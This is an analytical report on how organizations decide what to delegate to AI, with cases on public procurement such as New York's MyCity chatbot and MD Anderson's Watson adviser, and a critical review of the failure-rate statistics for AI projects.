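In the model, the supports are things the AI knows and the spans are the gaps between them. If the supports are scattered at random with density d, the average gap is 1/d, but the gap around a randomly chosen task averages 2/d. Doubling the AI's knowledge halves both averages, so the second is still twice the first. Users can therefore encounter surprising failures more often than a test suggests, even as both the tests and the AI improve.

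This result is theoretical, and it applies only if the test gives too little weight to the large gaps. An office can avoid the problem by testing on a random sample of its own cases. The model also implies that a system users would otherwise be right to refuse may become worth using once they can see where it is reliable. Gans argues that without this knowledge people may avoid a useful tool for fear of rare disasters, or adopt it and give it the wrong tasks.

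Managers also often ask about the wrong unit of work, such as a whole job. Ledingham, Hollins and colleagues (2026), in *AI and the Division of Labor in Public Sector Jobs and Teams*, extracted 2.7 million tasks from UK Civil Service job adverts and had eight AI models estimate how much of each task AI could do. Differences among tasks within the same role accounted for 65.3% of the variation in their estimates. Profession and grade together explained only 4.0%, so knowing that someone is a junior official in operational delivery, for example, is a poor guide to how much of their work AI could take on. The estimates are rough. Ledingham and colleagues cite a study in which three leading models rated tasks using identical instructions, and their average ratings differed by a factor of up to 3.6.

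Even for a single task, "Can AI do it?" may have no useful yes-or-no answer. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (Li, Aboutorabi and colleagues, 2026) models the cost of automating visual tasks such as inspecting images. Good accuracy is fairly cheap, but each further improvement costs more, so the cheapest choice is often to automate part of a task and pay people to do the rest. The paper estimates that automation is worthwhile for single firms for about 11% of the pay that goes to such tasks. The share is much larger when one supplier spreads the cost of development over many customers. Decision-makers who assume that AI must do all of a task or none of it will overlook partial automation, whether they decide for or against using AI.

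### Who decides and who knows the work

Better individual judgment helps only if it reaches the person who decides. In *Studying Up Public Sector AI* (2024), Kawakami, Coston and colleagues interviewed 16 people responsible for AI decisions in US public agencies. The interviewees' choices depended partly on their assumptions about others, including agency leaders, frontline workers and the communities the tools would affect. Legal, social and practical obstacles discouraged them from involving more of these people in the decision. They thought differences in knowledge and power made consultation difficult, and they wanted practical help with it.

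Sixteen interviews can't establish how common this is, but they suggest a plausible explanation for both errors. The decision-maker may know more about the software, often from its vendor, while a caseworker knows which claims go wrong and what staff do about them. If nobody asks the caseworker, the agency may automate a step that depends on hidden judgment. It may also never learn that staff spend two hours a day copying figures between screens and would gladly stop. Savings targets push agencies toward automation, as they did in Robodebt, and fear of a public failure pushes them away from it, regardless of what the system can do.

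Frontline workers aren't neutral judges either, because their jobs may be at stake. Their sense of which work is routine can also mislead. Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026), in *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, asked 202 US workers about 171 tasks. The more pointless workers found a task, the more they wanted AI to do it, and the less human involvement they thought it needed. The tasks that scored high on pointlessness included processing loan applications and preparing and reviewing legal documents, which can both involve decisions with serious consequences for other people. Ghia and colleagues did not test whether AI could do the tasks, and they note that work that feels pointless may still serve accountability.

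An agency should therefore ask workers for specific cases, because asking whether AI could do their jobs invites a self-interested guess. For example, it could ask for the last five claims that didn't fit the procedure, then give them to an AI system and check the results.

### When people keep work that a formula does better

Researchers have studied under-delegation for longer than over-delegation, because psychologists were comparing experts with formulas decades before modern AI. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) combined 136 studies that compared experts' judgments about health or behaviour with predictions from a formula or statistical table. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. Depending on the analysis, they were substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies and substantially worse in 6% to 16%, with about equal accuracy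 in the rest. The experts' training and experience made little difference, and they did worse relative to the formulas when they had information from an interview.

Ties also favour the formula when it costs less. But the comparison may unfairly favour the formula if the recorded outcome is a poor proxy, as with doctors scored on their patients' costs.

Paul Meehl, the psychologist who began this debate in 1954, gave an example of when to overrule a formula. It might predict that a man will go to the cinema tonight, but anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should overrule it. Good caseworkers catch cases like this. But many cases feel exceptional, and experts who overrule the formula too freely lose more from the false exceptions than they gain from the real ones.

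One reason people keep choosing the less accurate method is how they react to an algorithm's mistakes. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey had participants choose between a statistical model and a human forecaster, for instance to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts, and therefore errors, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform the human. The same researchers later found in another experiment that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly.

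Algorithm aversion is a reaction to errors that people have seen rather than a general dislike of machines. Fügener and colleagues note that it is therefore compatible with a 2019 study by Logg and colleagues, in which people preferred advice from an algorithm to advice from a person. People do not always react to errors this way. In the diagram experiment, raising the error rate from 10% to 50% cut the expected reward by $0.20, assuming new diagrams succeeded at the rate people had seen, but average bids fell by only $0.06, from $0.27 to $0.21. The comparison is rough because participants had to write their own prompts for the new diagrams, but it gives no sign that they overreacted to errors.

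### How quickly a judgment expires

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used driving as an example of something computers could not do. A driver turning left across oncoming traffic takes in so much at once that they found it hard to imagine anyone writing rules to reproduce it. The evidence at the time supported them. The US military held a desert race for driverless vehicles that March, and the best entrant covered less than eight miles. Nineteen months later, five vehicles completed a 132-mile course.

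Levy and Murnane were probably right that nobody could write the rules for driving, but engineers instead built systems that learn from examples. By November 2026, Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that month that the company's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026 found 82% fewer injury crashes than for comparable human drivers.

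Driving still doesn't belong on a list of solved tasks. On November 11, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides nationwide for the second time that year while its cars kept running on city streets. Almost any human driver would know not to drive around the police, so the incident looks like gross incompetence to anyone who judges the cars as they would a person. The crash record shows that the cars are not incompetent drivers, but it is an average and doesn't show that they can handle a closed freeway. Keeping them on city streets while engineers fix the problem is more sensible than concluding either that AI can drive or that it can't.

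Driving took years to go from a task computers couldn't do to one they could. With language models, a task can make that change in months, because an office can switch to a better model without building anything. A failed pilot is therefore evidence about one system on one date, with the instructions and data it had. How long the finding lasts depends on why the pilot failed. If the model misread long documents, the next version may read them correctly. A better model won't help if the file lacked the facts needed for the decision, or if the law requires an official to make it.

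The results of a successful pilot can also go out of date if the supplier replaces the model behind the service or the office starts receiving a different kind of claim. Most pilots are also too small to estimate the error rate precisely. A system that makes no mistakes in 50 cases could still have a true error rate of 5%, and one that makes five mistakes could have a rate anywhere from about 3% to 22%.

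### Who pays for each mistake

Since some misjudgment is unavoidable, it matters which mistake would do more harm. Suppose AI saves s on each case, makes errors at a rate of e(AI) where staff make them at a rate of e(staff), and each error costs c. If no other reason requires a person to decide, delegating is worthwhile when

s > (e(AI) − e(staff)) × c

If the AI makes fewer errors than the staff, the right-hand side is negative, so delegation is worthwhile even if it saves no money. An office that asks only whether the AI makes mistakes omits e(staff) from the comparison.

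The result can also depend on whose costs the office counts. Suppose the hypothetical benefits office would save $40 a case by delegating to AI, the AI is wrong in 3% of cases and staff in 1%, and a wrong decision costs the claimant $5,000 and the office $500. The extra errors cost an average of $110 a case, so delegating does more harm than good. But claimants bear $100 of that, so an office that counts only its own costs would expect to gain $30 a case and would over-delegate.

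If the error rates were reversed, with staff wrong in 3% of cases and the AI in 1%, keeping the work with staff would cost $150 a case, of which claimants would bear $100. These losses are much harder to see. People falsely accused by MiDAS could identify the system, sue the state and eventually win a settlement. A claimant wrongly refused by an overworked official may appeal, but will probably never know that a system the office decided not to use would have approved the claim.

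Averages don't capture one danger of over-delegation. Different caseworkers make different mistakes, but software can repeat the same one in thousands of cases before anybody notices. An office can limit this risk by starting with a small share of cases and with decisions that are easy to reverse. But if the AI is better, people whose cases stay with staff continue to face the higher error rate while the office decides whether to delegate more.

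## How does buying AI shape the problem definition?

An organization that decides to give a task to AI usually buys a system instead of building one. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) found that five of the seven US cities it studied could not develop AI themselves. Buying a system brings in a vendor that has already decided what its product is for, and it starts a legal process that turns early guesses about the problem into written obligations.

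### From stated need to acceptance test

A full public purchase has roughly six steps. A department describes what it needs, and staff research the market by reading about products and watching demonstrations. The office then publishes a tender, often called a request for proposals, unless it has an exemption. Staff score the bids and pick a winner, and lawyers for the two sides agree on a contract. Finally, the vendor delivers the system and the office checks it against the contract in an acceptance test.

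Before the hypothetical benefits office publishes its tender, it can change "detect fraud" to "reduce wrong payments" by editing a document. After publication, such a large change usually means restarting the tender, because other vendors might have bid for the new task. After the office signs the contract, the vendor has to agree to the change and will probably charge for it. The acceptance test won't reveal the mistake, because it checks whether the system meets the specification, which is to detect fraud.

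Bid scoring makes it hard for a vendor to point out that the office has asked for the wrong thing. Suppose the office awards up to 40 points for accuracy in detecting fraud, 30 for the project team and 30 for price. One company offers software that warns claimants when their pay is about to cross the limit, which would prevent more wrong payments. It gets full marks for team and price but none for detecting fraud, for a total of 60. A mediocre fraud detector that scores 25, 20 and 20 wins with 65.

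In one of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, ten employees scored proposals from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan, then met to choose three vendors for live demonstrations. Cities had to sign contracts before they could use AI systems behind vendors' paywalls, and they often didn't renegotiate afterwards. Once a system caused harm, several employees regretted the terms they had agreed to. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor discovered that the contract allowed it only five support calls.

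### Buying without a tender

Johnson and colleagues interviewed 19 city employees between December 2023 and June 2024, most of them in technology departments. They recruited through professional contacts, and the sample leans towards large cities.

The employees described several ways a city can acquire AI without a full tender. Staff can use free tools, or use a purchasing card for anything below a set price, which covers many subscriptions. Companies and universities donate systems, such as the predictive policing software Palantir gave New Orleans. A city can also "piggyback" on a contract that another government has negotiated, often without changing the terms. Vendors also add AI features to software that a city already uses, in which case the city may never have decided that it had a problem for AI to solve. Some employees struggled to turn these features off.

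The researchers conclude that cities most often acquire AI through routes like these. Nineteen interviews can't establish the proportion, but the price thresholds make the conclusion plausible. Cities use price as a proxy for risk, which works well enough for simple goods like pencils, but a cheap chatbot subscription is riskier than its price suggests if a caseworker uses it to help decide who gets a benefit.

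Some staff didn't know what to ask vendors. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might give false information. Others asked for evidence but couldn't interpret it. A privacy specialist could request a model's R-squared, a measure of how closely its predictions fit the data, but didn't know what value would be good enough. That depends on what the city will do with the predictions and how serious a mistake would be.

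Vendors also refused many requests, often by citing intellectual property. They withheld training data and would not report accuracy by demographic group or say whether they would train their models on the city's data. One vendor told an IT director that basic performance information was "proprietary". Her city required an AI review before any purchase and did not accept that answer, so she rejected the product. In other cities, reviewers could not stop purchases, and many went ahead anyway. Some vendors were more helpful, including one that explained where its autonomous drones were inaccurate, and the city wrote its rules to keep them out of those environments.

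### Inheriting the vendor's problem

An AI product comes with a task, often a target variable, and usually a measure of success, and buyers who don't choose their own will get the vendor's. Hospitals that bought the care management software in the 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues got a model that predicted future costs, even if they wanted to find the sickest patients. One city in the interviews got no performance evaluations from the vendor of its gunshot detection system after installation, and no advice on how to do them. Staff had to develop their own measures, which was extra work but let the city decide what counted as success.

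The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, tried to give buyers better information with its AI FactSheet, a form with 23 open questions for vendors. In *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues analysed 39 completed forms and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. Two researchers scored how much the answers disclosed on a scale of 1 to 3.

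Vendors were best at describing their products' intended use and its limits, for which 16 of the 39 forms got the top score. Twenty-two forms got the lowest score on training data. Twenty-one gave no performance results, although 18 of these named a measure such as accuracy. None of the reported tests used a public data set. One vendor claimed 90% accuracy in "internal testing" without describing the test cases. Another reported that its product cut the time spent writing reports by 70% to 90%, which doesn't show whether the reports were correct.

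Vendors have understandable reasons for leaving information off the form. The coalition publishes completed forms in a searchable registry, so vendors treat them as advertising and worry about what competitors will learn. Many vendors also build on another company's model and don't know what data it was trained on. Kuehnert and colleagues, who volunteered in the coalition during the study, recommend using the form to start a conversation and judging quality through audits, pilots or other tests.

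A buyer who relies on these forms will therefore learn a lot about the task the vendor chose but little about how well the product does it. One city finance specialist told the researchers that the programming didn't matter, only "how does it solve the problem?" That is the right question if the city has written down its own problem before reading the vendor's answer.

### New York's business chatbot

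In autumn 2023, New York City launched a chatbot to help business owners understand city rules. It was part of MyCity, a project to put city services on one website. The chatbot ran on Microsoft's AI service, and a company called Nuvalence helped the city's small business department with the project. According to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024), the city promised "trusted information" from more than 2,000 of its web pages.

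Reporters from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot in early 2024. It told them that employers could take workers' tips, that businesses could refuse cash and that landlords could turn away tenants who paid with housing vouchers. All three are illegal, with rare exceptions for the third. The city kept the chatbot running and added a warning not to use its answers as legal or professional advice, but the chatbot told a reporter that it could be used for professional business advice.

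The NYC Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) reports that the city could produce little evidence of testing its chatbot. The technology office supplied a one-page summary of a 2023 test, which didn't show whether anyone had looked for wrong or inconsistent answers. When the auditors tested it, the chatbot refused to answer a question about business trash disposal, then answered it in detail when they asked again.

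The office said the chatbot's answers were over 95% accurate. The auditors recalculated the rate using every question asked and got 84.8% to 92.7% for August 2025. In July and August 2025, 70 users rated an answer and 50 of them were unhappy, so the auditors reported 71% dissatisfaction. The office put negative feedback at about 2.25%, which is roughly 50 complaints out of the 2,200 questions asked. The office's figure treats everyone who didn't rate an answer as satisfied, while the auditors' figure depends on a few people who may not be typical. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot gave unlawful advice. The city could have measured that by asking someone who knew the rules to check a random sample of the chatbot's answers.

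The chatbot passes the flawless-system test, because one that always answered correctly would help businesses follow the law. The framing error was probably over-delegation. Language models often made things up in 2023, and the city let one answer legal questions unchecked when it could have limited the chatbot to finding and quoting the relevant page. A current model would probably get the question about tips right. The city's warning to check every answer also undermined its original goal of giving business owners a source they could trust.

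Most of the other problems the audit found were management failures. The city spent more than $100 million on MyCity as a whole, through more than 120 agreements with about 50 vendors. It paid one consultant $2.5 million but couldn't show the auditors the detailed plans and cost estimates the contracts required. The technology office said it had compared building MyCity with buying an existing product, but never produced the analysis. It rejected all seven of the audit's recommendations and said the auditors were applying a "rigid project management model".

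The audit also includes a possible case of under-delegation, though it involves simple rules and no AI. MyCity's childcare application doesn't warn parents when their income or their child's age appears to rule them out, and 46% of the 140,760 applications were ineligible. The office replied that state law leaves eligibility decisions to social services agencies, and that exceptions exist for homelessness and for children with special needs. Those are good reasons not to let software reject an application, but the city could still show parents a warning that mentions the exceptions.

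In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and said it cost around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by February 4, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). City & State's *Mamdani's government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026) reported that by July the mayor was facing calls both to expand and to restrict the use of new technology. That month the city announced five teams of technologists to work alongside its agencies, according to the NYC Mayor's Office's *Mayor Mamdani Launches "Public Interest Technology (PIT) Crew"* (2026). Such teams could question an agency's request before anyone writes a tender, although the city has described their job as building things.

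### MD Anderson's cancer adviser

A tender can fix a bad definition too early, but MD Anderson Cancer Center in Houston had the opposite problem. In June 2012 it signed a contract with IBM for a system called the Oncology Expert Advisor. The Texas Tribune (2013) reported that the system would use IBM's Watson computer to interpret patient records and medical literature and help doctors recommend treatments. According to CIO, the larger goal was for cancer doctors elsewhere to provide the same level of care as MD Anderson's.

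The project began with myelodysplastic syndrome, a group of blood cancers. After eight months it expanded to five more types of leukemia, and two years later to lung cancer. MD Anderson extended the IBM contract 12 times. It spent $62.1 million, according to The Cancer Letter's *Audit* (2017), including almost $40 million to IBM and over $21 million to the consulting firm PwC. By September 2016 the system was still not in clinical use and IBM had stopped supporting it. IBM and the university agreed that it was not ready for use with patients.

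According to Best Practice AI, IBM still considered the project a success and said the system agreed with experts 90% of the time. Agreement with experts is a reasonable proxy for the quality of the advice, but it doesn't show whether doctors at other hospitals would use the system or whether it could read their records. MD Anderson had planned pilots at two other hospitals that could have tested both, but they never took place.

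A University of Texas audit examined the project's purchasing, but not its science or management, and found that the project had not followed the required process for approving technology. Engadget (2017) reported that payments to IBM stayed just below the level that needed board approval and did not depend on meeting concrete goals. A management failure followed these contract failures when MD Anderson moved to new patient record software in 2016 and nobody updated the adviser to read it. The project had relied on the domain assumption that records would arrive in the old format, and the hospital's own change of software made it false.

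MD Anderson's framing error was to give Watson a task it couldn't do. The hospital didn't choose the wrong problem, since a flawless adviser would have served its goal. But Watson couldn't draw new findings from medical literature on its own or extract information from patient records as the researchers had expected, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* report quoted by Dark Daily. Economist Shane Greenstein said the project had set "the highest bar possible" for an immature technology, Advisory Board (2021) reported. Language models are now far better at reading medical notes, so a similar project today would have a much better chance of getting past this obstacle.

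The project also lacked data, a problem better software would not have solved. Lynda Chin, who led the project, said it needed data on more patients from more sources to improve significantly on standard care. The analyst Dinsmore, in *More Trainwreck Thoughts*, replies that the team knew this before it started. In his view, MD Anderson began with Watson and then looked for a use for it.

The changes from one disease to another are consistent with that view, but research projects often change direction for good reasons. An IBM manager said the focus had changed because the project was in an "evaluation phase", according to Becker's Hospital Review's *4 reasons MD Anderson put IBM Watson on hold*. The university's chancellor also said shifting goals were inevitable in research, but acknowledged that the records were too incomplete to show whether the contractors had met the revised milestones.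 Writing down each new goal and how to measure success would have given MD Anderson a regular occasion to ask whether the project was still worth continuing.

### What buyers should define first

Rules for buying AI now cover the problem definition to some extent. In May 2025 the engineering association IEEE (2025) released IEEE 3119-2025, a standard for governments that buy AI and automated decision systems. Its process starts with problem definition, before the tender, then covers vendor evaluation, product evaluation, contract negotiation and contract monitoring. Separate evaluations are sensible because a reputable vendor can still sell an office an unsuitable product. A related course, IEEE SA's *IEEE Responsible Procurement of AI Training*, teaches buyers to assess whether a product is fit for purpose. IEEE 3119-2025 was still current in April 2026.

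Under memorandum M-25-22, which the White House budget office issued in April 2025, US federal agencies should involve staff from several specialities early and work out whether they are likely to use the AI for "high-impact" decisions, such as those that affect people's rights or safety. They should tell vendors this in the tender and, where they can, test proposed systems before choosing one. The memorandum also encourages contracts that describe the result an agency wants and leave the method to the vendor. If the benefits office asked for "fewer wrong payments", the company with the warning software could compete. But the office could also ask for "more fraud detected" and still follow the memorandum.

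M-25-22 replaced an earlier memorandum, M-24-18, after about six months. In December 2025, the budget office added requirements for language model contracts in M-26-04. Because the rules are changing this quickly, a federal buyer should check which ones are in force before writing a tender.

Johnson and colleagues point out that most efforts to reform AI purchasing focus on formal tenders, so they miss tools bought on a purchasing card or added in a software update. Three of the seven cities had set up a separate AI review to deal with this. Such a review can include free tools, but only if employees report them or the city finds out some other way.

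### Is a tested product safer?

MyCity and MD Anderson's adviser were both largely custom projects, so a reader might conclude that organizations should buy finished products instead. An existing product has at least worked for somebody. New York's consultant advised that a finished product would cost less, take less time to set up and need less maintenance.

A product's record with other customers is good evidence about whether the software works at all. How well it predicts a new buyer's results depends on how similar the buyer's cases are to those customers' cases. Suppose a fraud detector catches 90% of fraudulent claims and wrongly flags 5% of honest ones. If 20% of a buyer's claims are fraudulent, 82% of the flagged claims will be fraudulent. If only 2% are, that figure drops to 27%, and investigators will spend most of their time on honest people.

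IBM also sold a separate product, Watson for Oncology, that relied on the expertise of Memorial Sloan Kettering Cancer Center in New York. According to Scientific American's *IBM Pitched Its Watson Supercomputer as a Revolution in Cancer Care*, its recommendations came from people who taught it how to treat particular kinds of patient. A hospital that bought it therefore got recommendations based on one cancer center's judgment. *The impact of artificial intelligence in medicine*, which describes its use by an Indian hospital group, warns that differences in medical practice and economic circumstances might limit its value.

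Later studies support that warning. *Leveraging artificial intelligence to support surgical oncology multidisciplinary team decision-making* reviewed 26 evaluations of the product from five countries. Its agreement with local teams of specialists ranged from 23% to 96%, and tended to be lower where patients had limited access to the treatments it recommended. A recommendation is little use to a patient who can't get the treatment. Disagreement alone doesn't prove that the software was wrong, however, since the local team may have been.

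Many offices now buy access to a general-purpose model, which has no fixed task or target variable. This frees them from the vendor's proxy, but the employee who writes the prompt may then define the problem alone. Trials of these models are also very cheap. One city in the interviews ran a generative AI pilot for $5. The benefits office could try a product on 200 anonymized past claims before signing a contract. If it drew those claims from all its wrong payments, not just proven frauds, it would also see how many wrong payments a fraud detector misses.

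## How often do AI projects fail because the problem was misframed?

Nobody knows how often AI projects fail because the problem was misframed. MiDAS, Robodebt and the MD Anderson adviser show that framing errors happen and can be expensive, but judges, auditors and reporters had already examined these cases, so they don't show how common such errors are. Researchers have tried to count failed AI projects more systematically, and companies regularly publish failure rates. Each count covers a different group of projects and defines failure differently, so the rates can't simply be averaged.

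### Systems that governments cancelled

In *Automating Public Services*, Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) found 61 automated decision systems that had been paused or cancelled, nearly all by public agencies. In 2020 they asked researchers and civil society groups in several countries for examples, then searched news reports and official documents for more. Of the 61 systems, 33 were in North America and 32 were for policing or law.

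Eighteen of the 61 were pre-emptive bans or moratoria, many of them on facial recognition. We can learn little from these about why projects fail, because there may never have been a project, though Redden and colleagues warn that some police forces may have already tried the technology through outside companies such as Clearview AI. Of the other 43 systems, agencies stopped 3 during development, 9 after a pilot and 31 after they had started using them. A search like this one will miss most projects that agencies drop early, because they rarely make the news, so these counts don't show that agencies usually notice problems late.

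Concerns about effectiveness contributed to 31 of the 61 decisions, civil society criticism or protest to 26, critical media investigations to 24 and legal action to 19. The average system had more than two such factors, so these figures don't show that half the systems failed because they were ineffective.

"Effectiveness" also has less to do with framing than the word suggests. Redden and colleagues define it as whether a system does what its designers intended, not whether they gave it the right task. By that definition, a perfect fraud detector is effective even if the office using it needed to reduce wrong payments of every kind. Framing errors may therefore be among the other factors. For example, Robodebt averaged people's incomes as its designers intended, but a court found the averaging unlawful.

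Redden and colleagues studied 12 of the systems in detail, and at least two, MiDAS and Robodebt, involved framing errors. But the researchers chose the 12 to compare fraud detection, child welfare and policing across countries, so two in 12 is not an estimate of how common framing errors are.

*The Fall of an Algorithm* (2024) covers 40 campaigns to get rid of an algorithm, though it is sometimes cited as a study of 40 abandoned systems. Organizations had abandoned 24 of the algorithms, and the other 16 were still in use. The researchers picked cases from different fields that had plenty of public documents, and stopped adding them when new ones revealed nothing new about how such campaigns unfold. That method is sensible for studying campaigns, but it can't show how often systems fail. The study also defines abandonment as a response to harm or potential harm, which excludes harmless projects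 dropped for being useless.

Even a well-documented case can be hard to classify, because the researcher may have to decide whose goal counts. One of the 40 is an Arkansas algorithm that drastically cut home care hours for many people on Medicaid. The state gave it up three years later, after a court ruled against it. If the state wanted to match care to need, the algorithm may have been a bad formula for a reasonable task. If the state mainly wanted to spend less, the algorithm may have done what officials asked, and the people who lost care would say officials had asked for the wrong thing.

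### What the people who build AI blame

Surveys and interviews can cover projects that never made the news. *Naming the Pain in Machine Learning-Enabled Systems Engineering* (Kalinowski, Mendez and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of people who build systems that use machine learning, which 188 people in 25 countries completed between January and April 2022. The researchers asked for the three main problems that lead to project failure and analysed the 139 answers that people listed first. Difficulty understanding the problem was the most common, followed by poor data and trouble managing expectations.

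This is probably the best direct evidence that framing matters, but the category is broader than framing errors. It can include a team that didn't know the business well enough or whose customer never answered questions. Such a team may have had the right task and run out of time. The definition of failure is also too narrow for this purpose. Kalinowski and colleagues counted a project as failed if it released no product or was cancelled because it didn't deliver the expected results, so the hospital software that predicted costs instead of health needs would have counted as a success.

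The survey also suggests why problems with understanding might be common. Only about 11% of respondents said that requirements engineers, who specialise in working out what a system is for, handled the requirements in their projects, compared with 56% for project leaders and 55% for data scientists. About 17% said that nobody documented the requirements. These figures are less precise than they look. The paper gives a 95% confidence interval of 11.06% to 11.34% for the first one, which is impossibly narrow for fewer than 200 people. A standard calculation gives about 7% to 16%, and even that assumes a random sample, whereas many respondents came from the researchers' partner companies. The survey also did not test whether projects with a requirements engineer fail less often.

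In *Industrial Practices of Requirements Engineering for ML-Enabled Systems in Brazil*, Alves, Villamizar and colleagues (2024) also found that people struggled to understand the problem they were supposed to solve. This is not independent confirmation, because the paper's 72 respondents are the Brazilian part of the same 188.

Alves and colleagues also repeat a claim that 87% of machine learning projects never reach production. Respondents to the full survey said that about 45% of their own projects had reached production, which means about 55% had not. Kalinowski and colleagues compare this result with a figure of 53% from the research firm Gartner, which leaves 47% that did not reach production. None of these is really a failure rate, because a project that never reaches production may have been a bad idea that the team was right to drop early.

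The American research institute RAND interviewed 65 data scientists and engineers for *The Root Causes of Failure for Artificial Intelligence Projects* (2024). According to *Why AI Readiness Is an Organizational Learning Problem, Not a Technology Purchase* (2026), the interviews pointed to five causes: decisions by leaders, poor data, technical staff chasing new technology, too little spending on infrastructure, and problems too hard for AI at the time. Of the interviewees from industry, 84% named leadership as the primary cause.

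That 84% includes leaders who misunderstood the problem or explained it badly, but also leaders who weren't prepared for the time and cost of cleaning data, which is a planning failure. It therefore isn't the share of failures due to misframing. Two of the other causes can also involve framing errors. Engineers who start from a fashionable technique may solve a problem nobody has, and giving AI a task beyond its ability is over-delegation. To count framing errors, someone would have to sort the interviews again.

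RAND also interviewed people who build models, and most of those in industry blamed the people instructing them. They see unclear requests firsthand and may be right, but an executive asked about the same projects might remember engineers who never explained what the data could support. Arvind Karunakaran, an assistant professor of engineering at Stanford, gives a less one-sided account. He told Stanford HAI, the university's AI institute, that something seems to go wrong in the earliest interactions between developers and other employees.

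### Where the 80% figure comes from

The claim that more than 80% of AI projects fail comes from other research that RAND cited, as ITPro reported. Many articles say RAND found this itself, but RAND didn't measure a failure rate, and its 65 interviews about causes couldn't have produced one.

The original source is probably *Want your company's A.I. project to succeed?* (Kahn, 2022), a Fortune profile of Arijit Sengupta. Sengupta is the chief executive of Aible, which sells software for building AI models and promises customers a benefit within 30 days. Kahn wrote that business leaders in "a slew of recent surveys" put the failure rate at between 83% and 92%, but didn't name the surveys. If this is the source, a number that people now attribute to a research institute began as executives' opinions.

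The figure has since come to look more authoritative. MyBusinessFuture describes RAND's research as a "meta-analysis" of 65 company AI projects between 2022 and 2025, and gives a success rate of 19.7%. RAND interviewed 65 people and published its report in 2024, so it can't have followed projects into 2025.

The profile also describes a contest that comes closer to a test of framing. Aible and the University of California, Berkeley ran it using data on 56,000 hospital patients. Teams had to find the discharge rule that would make the hospital the most money, given that unnecessary nights and readmissions both cost money. University data science students competed against tenth graders. Sengupta said the tenth graders won every time, because the older students concentrated on predicting discharges accurately and forgot about the money.

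That would be a good example of a proxy replacing the goal, but the tenth graders also used Aible's software, which looks for the model that best serves a chosen business goal. The older students could use any data science tools they liked. The contest therefore can't separate the effect of a better objective from the effect of the software, and the only account of the results comes from the company that sells it. (A hospital might also question whether making the most money was the right goal.)

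### Why two sets of abandoned projects look so different

Chappidi and Singh found 91 cases in which an organization had abandoned an AI system among 2,109 entries in a public database of AI incidents and controversies. They also surveyed people who work on AI and got 17 cases from 28 usable responses. Twelve of the 17 were abandoned projects. In the other five, the organization carried on although the respondent thought it should have stopped.

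| Factor in abandonment | Incident database (91 cases) | Survey (17 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethical concerns | 81 | 3 |
| Feedback from users, the public or others | 45 | 8 |
| Legal or regulatory concerns | 37 | 1 |
| Problems during development | 23 | 14 |
| Organizational problems | 10 | 9 |
| Lack of money, staff or computing power | 4 | 9 |

(The paper's text gives slightly different numbers for some of the incident cases, such as 26 with development problems.)

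Ethical concerns were a factor in 89% of the incident cases and 18% of the survey cases, while development problems were a factor in 25% and 82%, respectively. Both results can be accurate because the two methods find different projects. People add a case to an incident database when a system has caused harm or controversy, and 85% of the systems in these cases were already in use when their owners abandoned them. Outsiders could see the harm but not the arguments about budgets or data. Most of the abandoned projects in the survey never reached the public, so they had little chance to harm anyone, and the people who described them knew what had gone wrong with the data.

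Uneven reporting can distort the apparent reasons AI projects fail. Suppose companies abandon 1,000 AI projects, 900 quietly because of muddled goals or poor data and 100 after the projects harmed someone. If 1% of the quiet failures and 60% of the harmful ones reach a database, it will contain 9 quiet failures and 60 harmful ones. Harmful failures will make up 87% of the cases in the database but 10% of the abandoned projects.

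The survey has its own bias. Chappidi and Singh recruited through professional networks and workshops, and respondents were more willing to describe projects that had continued than abandoned ones. The survey covers only 17 cases, so a few different answers would change its results.

The category of development problems also covers much more than framing, including data sets that are too small, models that are too expensive to train, and targets that nobody can measure. A badly scoped project counts as an organizational problem instead. The individual cases are more informative. One team wanted to identify fishing operations with a high risk of labour abuses, but couldn't get reliable records of which vessels were offenders. It stopped while it was still turning the problem into a task for a model. In a case from the incident database, developers abandoned a system for predicting criminality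 only after they had built it, although the target had been just as impossible to measure at the start.

Four of the 12 abandoned projects in the survey ended while the team was still defining the problem or turning it into a technical task. Another ended at the evaluation stage, when the team realized the method a colleague was "set on" wasn't scientifically rigorous. In one of the projects that continued, a respondent had warned a client that a language model might make up lease details, but the client wanted AI first. Most respondents said their organization had no set process for deciding whether to build a system.

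Public explanations can mislead too. When Stanford researchers took down the language model Alpaca, critics were worried about misinformation, but the university's spokesperson cited the cost of running it. Cost may have been the real reason, or just an easier one to give. *The Fall of an Algorithm* also relied on public documents, and its researchers suspected that organizations had other reasons, such as pressure from shareholders.

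### Did 95% of generative AI pilots fail?

The best-known recent figure comes from *The GenAI Divide* (Challapally, Pease and colleagues, 2025), a July 2025 report by a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). The group interviewed representatives of 52 organizations, surveyed 153 senior leaders at conferences and reviewed over 300 public AI projects. Estrada (2025), covering the report in Fortune, gave the number of interviews as 150 and wrote that about 5% of AI pilots rapidly increased revenue and the vast majority stalled. News outlets soon turned this into a claim that 95% of pilots fail.

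The report's own numbers don't support that. In the report, 60% of organizations had looked into AI tools built for a specific business task, 20% had run a pilot and 5% had put one into successful use. The 5% is a share of all the organizations, including the 80% that never ran a pilot. Wiblin (2026) pointed out that about a quarter of those that ran one succeeded. Challapally and colleagues also counted organizations that never ran a pilot as failures when they described their results as a 95% failure rate.

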